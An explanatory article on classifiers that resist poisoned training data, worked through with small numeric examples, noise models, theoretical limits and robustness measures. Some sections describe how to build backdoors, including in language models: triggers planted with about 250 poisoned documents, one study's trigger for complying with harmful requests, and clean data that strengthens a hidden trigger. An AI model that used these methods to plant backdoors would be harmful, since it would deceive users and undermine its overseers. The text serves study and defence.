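# Classification algorithms that resist poisoned training data and outliers

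## How a few bad training examples mislead a classifier

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, and a digit reader sorts images of handwritten digits into ten classes. Programmers usually create a classifier by running a learning algorithm, or learner, on a training set of examples with known classes, rather than writing the rule by hand. The class recorded for each example is its label.

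Most training sets contain some bad examples. People mislabel data, instruments give wrong readings, and anyone who can send email to a filter's users can add examples to the filter's next round of training data. A handful of bad examples barely affects some learning algorithms, while a single one can badly mislead others. Simple arithmetic is enough to explain much of this difference.

### What a learner minimises

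To choose between candidate rules, a learner needs a score. The loss is a number for how badly a rule does on one example, small when the prediction agrees with the label and larger when it doesn't. Given examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where x is the input and y the label, a great many learners look for the rule f with the smallest average loss:

(1/n) · [ℓ(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + ℓ(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) explains that practical versions usually add a penalty for complicated rules, so that the learner does not just memorise its examples.

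Users care about test error, though, which is the share of new examples that the trained classifier gets wrong. Average loss on the training set is a good proxy for test error as long as training examples and later inputs come from the same distribution, which Barreno and colleagues call the stationarity assumption. An attacker with some control over the training set can easily break this assumption.

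### One point against a mean

Suppose each input is a single number. Class A has the training values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and class B has 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13. The classifier computes the mean of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the nearer mean. The means are 3 and 11, so the boundary is halfway between them, at 7, and the classifier labels all ten training points correctly.

Adding an eleventh example, at 61 with the label A, raises the mean of A to (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 61)/6, or 12.67, while the mean of B stays at 11. The mean of A is now above the mean of B, so the classifier assigns everything below the new cut, 11.83, to B. It mislabels all five of the original A points, along with 12 and 13. It gets only 9, 10 and 11 right, which is 3 of the 10 clean points and worse than tossing a coin.

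With medians in place of means, almost nothing happens. The median of A moves from 3 to 3.5, the cut moves from 7 to 7.25, and all ten clean points stay correct. Sliding the bad point out to six million makes no further difference, because the median depends on the order of the values and ignores how far away the last one lies. The protection does run out. Four bad points at 61 leave every clean point correct, but a fifth drags the median of A to 33 and all the clean A points go to B. (Statisticians call the smallest fraction of bad data that can make an estimate arbitrarily bad its breakdown point.)

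Both rules are standard options in *NearestCentroid*, a classifier in the widely used Python library scikit-learn. According to its documentation, the mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the examples and the median minimises the sum of plain distances, which is why the two behave so differently. With squared distances, each example pulls on the centre in proportion to how far away it is. When the centre of A is at 3, the point at 61 pulls with a strength of 58, while no clean A point pulls with a strength above 2. With plain distances, every example pulls equally hard, so the point at 61 pulls no harder than a point at 5.

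In this example, the attacker does more harm with a moderately distant point than with an extreme one. Any value strictly between 51 and 63 leaves three of the ten clean points correctly classified. A point at 81 pushes the mean of A to 16 and the cut to 13.5, so all ten clean points go to B, which is correct for five of them. The most harmful bad example depends on the rest of the training data, so a random error will seldom be that harmful.

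### Why common learners share the weakness

Other kinds of average share the mean's weakness. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) studied a group of computers that train one model together. Each computer proposes a change to the model's parameters, and a central server averages the proposals. They proved that a single rogue computer can force the average to take any value, and that the same holds for any weighted sum in which every weight is non-zero. The rogue computer works out what the others have contributed, subtracts it from the target, divides by its own weight, and sends the result. In the example above, an attacker who wants the mean of A to be m adds a point at 6m − 15, which is where the 61 comes from.

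A training example can do less damage than a rogue computer. It can affect the classifier only through the loss, and its input values may be limited. A pixel, for instance, cannot be brighter than white. The result therefore applies only in part to training data. The average still gives every example the same weight, 1/n, regardless of whether the example is believable or where it came from.

Even within realistic limits, a single poisoned example can greatly increase a classifier's error. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a support vector machine, which separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can. They trained it on 100 examples to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart (7 from 1, 9 from 8, 4 from 0). Then they took one image, flipped its label, and adjusted its pixels step by step in whichever direction raised the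 error most. In the runs they illustrate, that single image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The finished image is a smudged digit, a 7 whose lower stroke has straightened towards a 1, rather than an extreme outlier.

In that experiment, the attacker knew the learner and the whole training set. Biggio and colleagues concede that this is generally unrealistic, but point out that an attacker could use a similar dataset instead. The experiment also used only 100 examples, which is very few. When they repeated the attack with more planted points over many random samples, the error rose steadily with the share of planted points but varied a good deal from run to run.

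### Accidents, rarities and attacks

The point at 61 is an outlier, a training example far from the bulk of the data. No learner can tell from the number alone how it got there. Someone may have mistyped a 6, an attacker may have planted the point, or it may be a correct but unusual member of A. If it is correct, the median rule wrongly assigns it, and every future A like it, to B, because 61 is nearer to 11 than to 3.5. The mean rule gets 61 right but misclassifies seven of the ten ordinary points.

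Real data has the same ambiguity. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reproduces actual emails that look like attacks on a spam filter. Several consist of many rare words, and at least one has no sales pitch. Whatever the senders intended, a filter trained on these emails would probably come to treat the rare words as signs of spam.

Accidental errors tend to be milder, because nobody chose them for their effect. Relabelling the 13 in the example as an A changes the means to 4.67 and 10.5 and moves the cut to 7.58, but the classifier still makes no errors. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) ran a larger version of this test on 8,000 images of handwritten digits, replacing a random fifth of the labels with wrong ones. This is a crude attack, but also a fair imitation of careless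 labelling. The accuracy of logistic regression, a standard learner that minimises average loss, fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. The accuracy of a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, fell only from 94.8% to 94.0%. The seven-point loss for logistic regression matters, but it took 1,600 wrong labels. The experiment by Biggio and colleagues allows a more direct comparison, because their attack began with a single mislabelled image, and the image did far more damage after they adjusted it than it did with the flipped label alone.

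Poisoned training data need not be mislabeled or consist of outliers, so a careful clean-up may not remove it. Barreno and colleagues describe such an attack on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam. The attacker sends emails containing a dictionary's worth of ordinary words, and the user correctly marks them as spam. When the filter retrains, it treats those words as stronger signs of spam and starts to filter out legitimate mail. Nelson found that 101 such messages, added to an initial training set of 10,000, made the filter unusable.

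### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a learner produces. In evasion, the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters an input to the finished classifier so that the classifier gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. With the clean cut at 7, an attacker can evade the classifier by lowering a B item from 9 to 6.9. Spammers do this when they misspell telltale words. Medians don't help against evasion because the training data isn't corrupted.

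In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training set so that the classifier behaves normally until an input contains a chosen trigger, then adds that trigger to any input they want misclassified. Backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test inputs, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025), although an attacker can also plant one by controlling the training code.

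The small example can hold a backdoor if each input gets a second number, a mark that is 0 throughout the clean data. Plant one example with value 3, mark 24 and label A. The mean value of A stays at 3, and its mean mark rises from 0 to 4. For inputs with mark 0, the cut shifts only from 7 to 6, so all ten clean points remain correct and a test on clean data finds nothing wrong. For inputs with mark 24, the cut is at 18. Anyone who knows about the mark can now turn every B in the data into an A. (Medians would have stopped this particular attack, because the median mark of A is still 0.)

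Real backdoors work in much the same way and are hard to notice for the same reason. Khan and Abusaqer stamped a white square, three pixels by three, into the corner of 5% of their training images and relabelled those images as class 0. Although the random forest had tolerated wrong labels, it then classified every stamped digit as class 0, while its accuracy on clean digits stayed at 94.8%. The trigger worked at least 96.7% of the time across both of their image collections, three learners and several poisoning rates.

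A huge training set doesn't prevent the problem either. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents meant to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred such documents were too few, but 250 created the backdoor in models of every size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, but the same pattern appeared when the team fine-tuned a finished model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

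### A taxonomy of attacks

Most writers on the subject still classify attacks using a scheme that Barreno and colleagues set out for security systems such as spam filters. The scheme makes three separate distinctions. An attack can influence training ("causative") or act only on the finished classifier ("exploratory"). It can aim to violate the system's integrity, by getting harmful inputs through, or its availability, by making legitimate ones fail. It can also be targeted at particular inputs or indiscriminate. The first two distinctions give four combinations, which Barreno and colleagues illustrate with spam examples.

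| | Integrity: spam gets through | Availability: legitimate mail suffers |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack on training** | The spammer sends harmless messages that reuse the words of a coming campaign, so the retrained filter lets the campaign pass | The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, so the retrained filter blocks normal mail |
| **Attack on use** | The spammer misspells suspicious words or swaps in synonyms | The attacker sends spam in the victim's name, and the bounces and angry replies bury the victim's inbox |

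Each of the four kinds of attack can be targeted or indiscriminate, which makes eight classes. But Barreno and colleagues regard the axes as matters of degree, especially the one between targeted and indiscriminate. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is indiscriminate. A targeted version uses only words that the attacker expects in one particular email, such as a competitor's bid, to make the filter block that email.

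The scheme is still in use, but "poisoning" and "evasion" have largely replaced its terms "causative" and "exploratory", as *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) notes. "Availability" originally referred to false alarms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) widened it to cover any attack that causes enough errors, whether false alarms or missed detections, to make the system useless. It also added a third violation, the theft of private information. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) divides poisoning into availability attacks, which lower a model's overall usefulness, and integrity attacks, which implant particular behaviours such as backdoors.

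Some authors call an attack "targeted" when it is aimed at chosen inputs, and others when it is aimed at a chosen wrong answer. An attack can fit one definition without fitting the other. The white square, for example, works on any digit but always produces a 0. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, therefore records separately which inputs an attack affects and which error it causes.

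All of these schemes classify attackers. NIST's taxonomy expressly excludes failures that occur without an attacker, so it does not cover a mistyped 61, even though the typo moves the mean of A as far as a 61 planted by an attacker.

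## Kinds of corruption, from random label errors to a planning attacker

A wrong value does the same damage whether it was mistyped or planted, so learning theorists mostly ignore motive. They describe corruption by what can change in the training set, who or what chooses the changes, and how much they know when choosing. Each description is called a noise model, and its noise rate, η, is roughly the share of training examples that can be corrupted. A learner with a strong guarantee under one noise model may have none under another.

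Nearly all the models of corruption modify PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a model with clean data that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The true rule belongs to a known class of rules, and the learner receives independent inputs from some distribution, each with its correct label. With high probability, the learner must return a rule that errs on at most a small share of new inputs from that distribution. In most of this work, it must do so for every possible distribution.

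### Wrong labels

Random classification noise, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced in 1988, is the mildest model and involves no attacker. Each label flips with the same probability η, below one half, independently of the input and of every other label. A rule that errs on a share e of inputs disagrees with a share η + (1 − 2η)e of the noisy labels, which is smallest when e is zero. At η = 20%, the true rule disagrees with 20% of the labels and a rule with 10% error disagrees with 26%. With enough examples, the true rule can therefore be distinguished from worse ones, even when η is close to one half. A learner still has to find it, and some popular methods, including boosting, can fail under even a little random noise.

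Real labelling errors are seldom so uniform, since people confuse a 4 with a 9 more often than a 0 with a 1. Massart noise, or bounded noise, allows for this by letting the label of each input x flip with its own probability η(x), up to a cap η. One can picture an adversary who sets these probabilities in advance but cannot control the random flips. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) traces the idea to Robert Sloan, who defined an equivalent model in 1988.

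If the cap η is below one half, the correct label is still more likely than the wrong one at every input, so unlimited data and computing time would again be enough to find the true rule. Finding it efficiently is harder. Halfspaces are rules that separate two classes with a straight line, or a flat surface in higher dimensions. Efficient algorithms can learn them to any accuracy under random noise. Under Massart noise, no efficient algorithm was known to reliably beat guessing until *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) presented one. The rule it learns disagrees with at most slightly more than a share η of the noisy labels.

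That guarantee can be weak. If the cap is 30% but most labels flip only 1% of the time, the true rule may disagree with little more than 1% of the labels, while the guarantee still allows 30% error. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) gives strong evidence that efficient learners can't do much better in general, assuming that a widely trusted cryptographic problem is hard. Massart noise causes no more errors than random noise with the same η, but it is much harder to handle because the algorithms for random noise rely on every label having the same chance of being flipped.

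In adversarial label noise, usually called agnostic noise, an adversary picks a labelling that differs from the true one on at most a fraction η of inputs. It does this before the learner gets any examples, and the learner sees only the adversary's labels. The adversary can concentrate the errors on one kind of input. If every 4 with a closed top is labelled 9, nothing in the data shows that those labels are wrong. In a variant called nasty classification noise, the adversary sees the sample before flipping labels. According to *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026), the two versions are equivalent up to polynomial factors in data and computing time.

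Against either version, a learner that gives one fixed answer per input cannot guarantee an error below 2η. Suppose two rules disagree only on one very common input, which makes up 10% of the data. An adversary who flips half of that input's labels, or 5% of all labels, makes both rules fit the data equally well, so the learner may choose the wrong rule and have an error of 10%. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) likewise finds that a poisoning budget only slightly above ε/2 can force a learner that minimises training errors to return a rule with error ε.

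### Wrong examples

In the remaining models, both the input and the label can be corrupted. In Huber contamination, a model from robust statistics, each example comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − η and from some other distribution with probability η. The adversary knows the true rule and may choose any contaminating distribution, but must choose it before the sample is drawn. For example, the adversary might submit the point 61 with the label A at every opportunity. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) uses a mixture of this kind, in which each training example is independently poisoned with a fixed probability.

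Under malicious noise, which Valiant proposed in 1985, a coin toss for each example also determines whether it is corrupted. If it is, an adversary with unlimited computing power chooses what the learner sees instead, knowing the true rule, the distribution and everything the learner has seen so far, but not the examples still to come. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li justify giving the adversary this much power partly because faulty transmission equipment or hardware may fail only rarely but corrupt data unpredictably when it does, and a worst-case model covers any such error. In a stronger version, the adversary sees the whole sample before changing anything, but the coin tosses still determine which examples it can change.

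Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) removed that last protection in *PAC learning with nasty noise*. Their adversary sees the whole sample, chooses which examples to remove, and replaces them with anything it likes. The only restriction is that the number of replacements must follow the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability η. Choosing what to remove gives this adversary more power than a malicious one, which can only add bad examples to a random selection of good ones. A nasty adversary can delete every example of a rare kind of input, leaving the learner no evidence that such inputs exist.

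In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that, for learners that run in a reasonable time, how much deletions matter depends on what the learner knows about its inputs. If a learner has to work for every input distribution, deletions add little, because deleting examples amounts to changing the distribution. As Blanc later stated the result, a learner with error τ under malicious noise yields one with error of about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. The added η covers the deleted inputs, on which the learner may always be wrong.

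For a learner that works only on one known distribution, the gap between the rates of malicious and nasty noise it can tolerate can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Blanc and colleagues construct a class of rules that is efficiently learnable with malicious noise at some rate, but no efficient learner reaches even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at, say, a thousandth of that rate. Each rule contains a secret key, which the examples reveal many times over. A malicious adversary can add examples that contradict the good ones, but the learner can use the contradictions to identify which parts of the key are in doubt. A nasty adversary can replace the good examples outright, leaving no contradictions to detect. Blanc and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is artificial. For the broad family of learners that discard contradictory pairs, the tolerable rates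 differ by at most a factor of about two.

### Attacks on one chosen input

All of these models measure the adversary's success by the learner's overall error. Many real attackers care about only one input, such as their own product in a recommendation engine or one piece of malware. In the small example, class A lies at 1 to 5, class B lies at 9 to 13, and the cut is at 7, halfway between the means. Suppose the attacker wants an item at 7.5, which belongs to B, to be classified as A. One planted point at 12 with the label A raises the mean of A to 4.5 and the cut to 7.75. The item is now classified as A, but all ten clean points are still classified correctly, so testing on them would not reveal the attack.

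Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, give this attacker the powers of the nasty adversary plus advance knowledge of the test input. The attacker can use its whole corruption budget against that input and choose different corruptions for each target. The learner doesn't know which input is the target, so it has to protect all of them. Balcan and colleagues show that, roughly, an input can be protected if every rule that fits the data almost perfectly gives it the same label. Where such rules disagree, the attacker can make any of them look like the truth, and no learner can guarantee a correct answer.

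Targeted attacks don't need wrong labels. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) describe several in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey of poisoning. In a feature collision attack, the attacker starts with an ordinary, correctly labelled image b from the class that the target t should end up in. The attacker then looks for an altered image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

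where f(x) is the list of features that a neural network computes from x. The first term pulls x towards the target in the network's features, and the second keeps it looking like b to a person. A learner that trains on x will tend to put the target in b's class. The method works best when the victim reuses a public pre-trained network, so that the attacker can guess f. It is brittle when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network and training settings. A later method called Witches' Brew instead chooses poisons that push the training process in the direction the attacker wants. It worked on networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

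The defender often can't compute how large a budget such an attack needs. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved that, for an attacker who can change only labels, finding the smallest number of changes that flips one prediction is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers. No known efficient method always finds this number, so they compute upper and lower bounds on it.

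### The Kearns and Li limit

Kearns and Li worked out how much malicious noise even the best possible learner could tolerate, using a short argument that also applies to the small example. Suppose inputs take the values 1 to 5 and 9 to 13 equally often, and the true cut is at either 7 or 4.5. The two rules disagree only about the value 5, which makes up 10% of inputs.

Suppose the correct rule labels values below a cut A and values above it B, and the learner must work out whether the cut is at 4.5 or 7. The learner receives 1,100 examples, 100 of them from an attacker who always sends a 5 with the wrong label. Of the 1,000 clean examples, about 100 are 5s, and the two rules agree on the other 900. If the cut is at 7, the clean 5s are labelled A and the attacker's are labelled B. If the cut is at 4.5, the labels are swapped. In both cases the learner sees about 900 examples on which the rules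 agree, and equal numbers of 5s labelled A and B, about 100 each. More data of the same kind or more computing power would not help it tell the cases apart. Whichever label it chooses for 5, it will be wrong on about 10% of inputs in one of the two cases.

In general, let the rules disagree on a share e of inputs. Clean examples make up 1 − η of the data, so disputed inputs with their correct labels make up (1 − η)e. The two cases look identical once the attacker's share matches this:

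η = (1 − η)e, which gives η = e/(1 + e)

For e = 0.10, the result is 0.10/1.10, or 9.1%, which matches the 100 in 1,100 above. An attacker with a higher rate can use the surplus to send clean examples. Equivalently, an attacker with rate η can force an error of η/(1 − η).

Kearns and Li's proof handles the examples of the two classes separately. It needs only two rules that, across four inputs, give every combination of labels. Almost any useful set of rules contains such a pair. In *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1999) add that learners need ever more examples as the noise rate approaches the limit.

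The attacker in this argument plans very little. It inserts the same example every time, regardless of what the learner has seen, so the limit applies to Huber contamination as well as to malicious noise.

Learners that train on examples of only one class tolerate far less corruption. Kearns and Li considered rules that require a particular combination of n yes-or-no features. A learner trained only on inputs that meet the rule cannot reliably keep its error below e once the fraction of malicious examples reaches e/(n − 1). With 101 features and a target error of 10%, this threshold is one malicious example in a thousand.

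### What the limit leaves open

Once an attacker supplies 9.1% of the data, no learner with fixed answers can guarantee an error below 10% on every distribution. That much bad data doesn't always lower accuracy by 10 points, however. The argument relies on wrong labels and a carefully chosen distribution, as Mahloujifar (2018) points out. If the value 5 made up only 1% of inputs, the same two rules would disagree on 1% of them, and the same attack would lower accuracy by one point.

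The argument also fails when the learner has outside information. A single 5 with a label guaranteed to be genuine would determine where the cut is. Blanc gives a less obvious case, in which a clean sample of unlabeled inputs lowers the error that a nasty adversary can force.

The limit also holds only if the learner gives a fixed answer for each input. A rule that tosses a coin whenever it meets a 5 is wrong on 5% of inputs in both cases, instead of 10% in one of them. The limit therefore does not carry over to coin-tossing rules, although Kearns and Li remark that all their results do. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that randomness lowers the achievable error, and Blanc proved that ½ · η/(1 − η) is achievable with a reasonable number of examples for any class that can be learned at all. Blanc's learner takes majority votes among up to seven rules from the class and chooses at random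 between such votes.

The table compares the models at a noise rate of 5%. It gives the lowest error that a learner can guarantee with unlimited data and computing time but no knowledge of the input distribution.

| Noise model | What the adversary chooses | When | Fixed answers | Coin tosses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | – | 0% | 0% |
| Massart | Each input's chance of a wrong label, up to the cap | Before the sample | 0% | 0% |
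| Adversarial labels | Which labels are wrong | Before or after the sample | 10% | 5% |
| Huber | The distribution of bad examples | Before the sample | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Malicious | Each bad example | As its turn comes | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Nasty | Which examples to replace, and with what | After seeing the sample | 10% | 7.5% |

The corruption models can't be strictly ranked from weakest to strongest. An adversary who can only change labels forces a larger error than a malicious adversary who can invent whole examples, because each flipped label removes a correct example and adds a wrong one.

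Blanc also shows that fixed answers do worse only because some inputs recur often, as the 5 does here. If no single input is common, a learner can turn the coin-tossing rule into a fixed one with about the same error. Photographs and emails seldom repeat exactly, so the last column is probably the better guide for them.

Most of these error levels can be achieved in principle. The rule that disagrees least often with the training data achieves those in the "fixed answers" column, but finding that rule can take an impractical amount of computing.

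### A fraction or a count

In every model so far, the attacker corrupts a fixed fraction of the data, so doubling the training set also doubles the number of bad examples. Many real attackers can corrupt only a fixed number of examples. Someone who can get 250 emails into a spam filter's training set doesn't gain another 250 when the filter's owner collects more mail. Under the limits above, a fixed number of bad examples should matter less as the training set grows.

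In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute showed that the poisoned share of the training data makes little difference to backdoors in language models. They trained 72 models. The usual amount of training data is about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, which comes to 12 billion tokens for their smallest model and 260 billion for their largest. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. Using 250 of these documents had a similar effect on the smallest and largest models, although they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, about twenty times their share of the largest model's. The share again made little difference when the team trained the two smaller sizes on half or double the usual amount of data.

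The result held in other settings. The team resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. In their fine-tuning experiment with harmful requests, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to succeed.

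Kearns and Li's arithmetic helps to explain this. An attacker must control a share e/(1 + e) of the training data to confuse the learner about a share e of inputs. If the trigger never occurs in clean data, e is zero for the inputs that contain it, so the required share is also zero. However many clean examples there are, none contradicts the planted ones. The arithmetic doesn't explain why the number is 250 rather than 5. Souly and colleagues suspect that the behaviour sticks only after a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data.

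In its own account of the study, Anthropic stresses that these were simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start survives the later safety training that commercial models go through. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. They also do not know whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents.

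### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the team mixed in 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time for Michael and never for anyone else.

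Longer training did not explain the effect. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%. With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of them were poisoned and disappeared when all were poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the learner can't tell which one goes with German. It tends to credit the task, which is the more prominent feature. Clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves only the name to explain it. In their model, the share of the behaviour that appears when someone uses the trigger is

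L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how strongly the learner resists crediting the task and the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03, and 100,000 closely matched clean examples raise it to 0.76. If the clean data are unrelated to the task, q is zero and adding more of them does nothing.

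The formula fits the overall shape of the results but doesn't explain all of them. One of the two language models learned the backdoor from poisoned lists alone when trained on about 50,000 of them, which the formula can't account for. At very low poisoning rates, adding more clean data eventually weakened the effect again. In some settings, general instruction data also strengthened the effect a little, though it should have been irrelevant.

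A suspicious batch of training data can pass a test when checked alone and still create a backdoor when combined with the rest of the data. The fraction or number of poisoned examples doesn't fully describe such an attack, because its strength also depends on what the clean examples contain.

### From language models to classifiers

A language model is a kind of classifier, because at each step it assigns the text so far to one of many thousands of possible next tokens. It learns by minimising an average loss. Whether clean data dilutes a backdoor depends on the learner. In the small example with a second number for a mark, there were five clean points in each class, and one planted point with mark 24 moved the cut for marked inputs from 7 to 18. With 500 clean points in each class, the same planted point moves the cut only to 7.14, and the backdoor is gone. This happens because a class mean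 blends the trigger with everything else. A neural network can learn a separate response to the trigger, so the number of planted points matters more for learners of that kind.

Clarke and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they repeated their experiment on a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits. They planted 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7, among 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The patch then made the network classify nearly any 0 to 4 as a 7, and still did so after they added 9,000 clean images of those digits. The language models studied by Souly and colleagues behaved similarly, although the training set for the digit network grew less than fivefold.

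The clean images also spread the backdoor to digits that the attacker had not tampered with. The network classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s without the clean images and 60.5% with them, when it classified at most 0.3% of unpatched digits as 7s. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the figure to 6.2%, so the increase came from the contrast between patched and unpatched versions of the same digits.

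Neither study tested attacks on overall accuracy, for which the fraction of poisoned examples is still the natural measure. In these attacks, clean examples directly offset bad ones, as in the Kearns and Li argument, and when Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines, the error rose with the share of planted points. It is less clear whether the fraction is also the right measure for attacks on a single ordinary input. It would be if the lethal dose conjecture is correct, since the conjecture says that the number of poisoned examples a good learner can withstand grows in proportion to the size of its training set.

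## Ways to measure how robust a learner is

Statisticians were measuring robustness long before attacks on spam filters began. Their two main measures, the breakdown point and the influence function, describe how far bad data can move an estimate such as the mean of a class. But users of a classifier care about its labels, and a large shift in an estimate may change none of them while a modest shift changes most. Later measures are therefore based on the classifier's predictions.

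### Breakdown point and influence function

*A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971) defined the breakdown point, which David Donoho and Peter Huber later simplified for finite samples. In one version, the breakdown point is m/(n + m), where n is the number of clean values and m is the smallest number of added values that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from its value on the clean data.

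In the small example (A at 1 to 5, B at 9 to 13, cut at 7), one added value can move the mean of A anywhere, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/6. It takes at least five added values to do the same to the median, so the median's breakdown point is 5/10.

Conventions for defining the breakdown point differ, which matters for small samples. If the attacker replaces values instead of adding them, it takes three replacements to break the median of five values, giving a breakdown point of 3/5. *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine* (2014) instead reports the largest tolerated fraction, which is 2/5 for the same median. Both fractions approach 1/2 as the sample grows.

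*Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) shows that an estimate of a centre that shifts along with the data cannot have a breakdown point above about 1/2. Suppose half the sample is the numbers 1 to 5 and the other half is 1,000,001 to 1,000,005. Either half could be the clean one, and the estimate cannot be near both.

The influence function measures the effect of a very small amount of bad data. It mixes a tiny share ε of data at the value x into the clean distribution F and divides the resulting movement in the estimate T by ε:

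IF(x) = lim (ε → 0) [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε

Here δₓ is a distribution with all its weight on x. For the mean, the result is x minus the mean, which grows without limit as x moves away. For the median of a smooth distribution, the result has the same size however far away x is. Similarly, adding x to class A in the small example moves the mean by (x − 3)/6 but the median by at most 0.5.

Estimators of a centre that limit each value's influence often have a high breakdown point. Huber (1984) proved in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* that the breakdown point is 1/2 if the loss is symmetric and each value's influence is bounded and never decreases with its distance from the estimate. The median meets these conditions.

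An estimator with a high breakdown point can still have a large error. Taking the median of each coordinate separately leaves a small error in every coordinate, and Vepakomma explains in *Robustness in train and test time* that the combined error grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. If 5% of the data is bad and the clean data is normally distributed, an attacker can move each median by about 0.07 standard deviations. Across the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image, the combined error is about 1.8 standard deviations, even though the breakdown point is 1/2.

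### The pull of a distant example

Logistic regression and support vector machines don't compute class centres. They choose a rule f(x) = w·x + b and assign x to A if f(x) is positive and to B if it is negative. With labels y = +1 for A and −1 for B, the margin u = y·f(x) is positive when the rule is right. The two learners use these losses:

- **Hinge loss (support vector machine):** max(0, 1 − u)
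- **Logistic loss:** log(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

The gradient of an example's loss with respect to w measures how strongly the example influences the rule. For the hinge loss, its size is ‖x‖ when the margin u is below 1 and zero when u is above 1. For the logistic loss, it is ‖x‖/(1 + eᵘ), which approaches ‖x‖ as u becomes very negative. The slope of either loss never exceeds 1 in size, but the gradient multiplies that slope by the input, which may be unbounded, so Huber's result for centres does not guarantee that these classifiers are robust.

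A point's distance from the other data does not by itself harm a classifier. If the point at 61 had the label B, the clean rule would classify it correctly by a wide margin, and the point would barely affect the fitted rule. *Robust algorithms for Regression, Classification and Clustering*, in the scikit-learn-extra documentation, therefore defines outliers by unusually high loss rather than by distance from the other data.

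The same point, labeled A, makes the hinge-loss learner choose a rule that ignores the input. The rule f(x) = (7 − x)/2 classifies all ten clean points correctly with zero loss, but its margin on the point at 61 is −27, which gives a loss of 28. The rule f(x) = 1, which assigns everything to A, has a loss of 2 on each of the five B points and zero elsewhere, for a total of 10. No other rule of this form has a lower total, so the learner chooses f(x) = 1. Any single point beyond 41 with the label A has the same effect.

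Capping the loss prevents this. The ramp loss is the hinge loss with a cap, for example min(1, max(0, 1 − u)). The correct rule now incurs a loss of 1 for the point at 61, while the rule that assigns everything to A incurs a loss of 5. Once an example reaches the cap, small changes to the rule do not change its loss, so the example does not influence those changes. *Safe Sample Screening for Robust Support Vector Machine* (2019) explains that a noisy example can influence the result no more than any other misclassified point.

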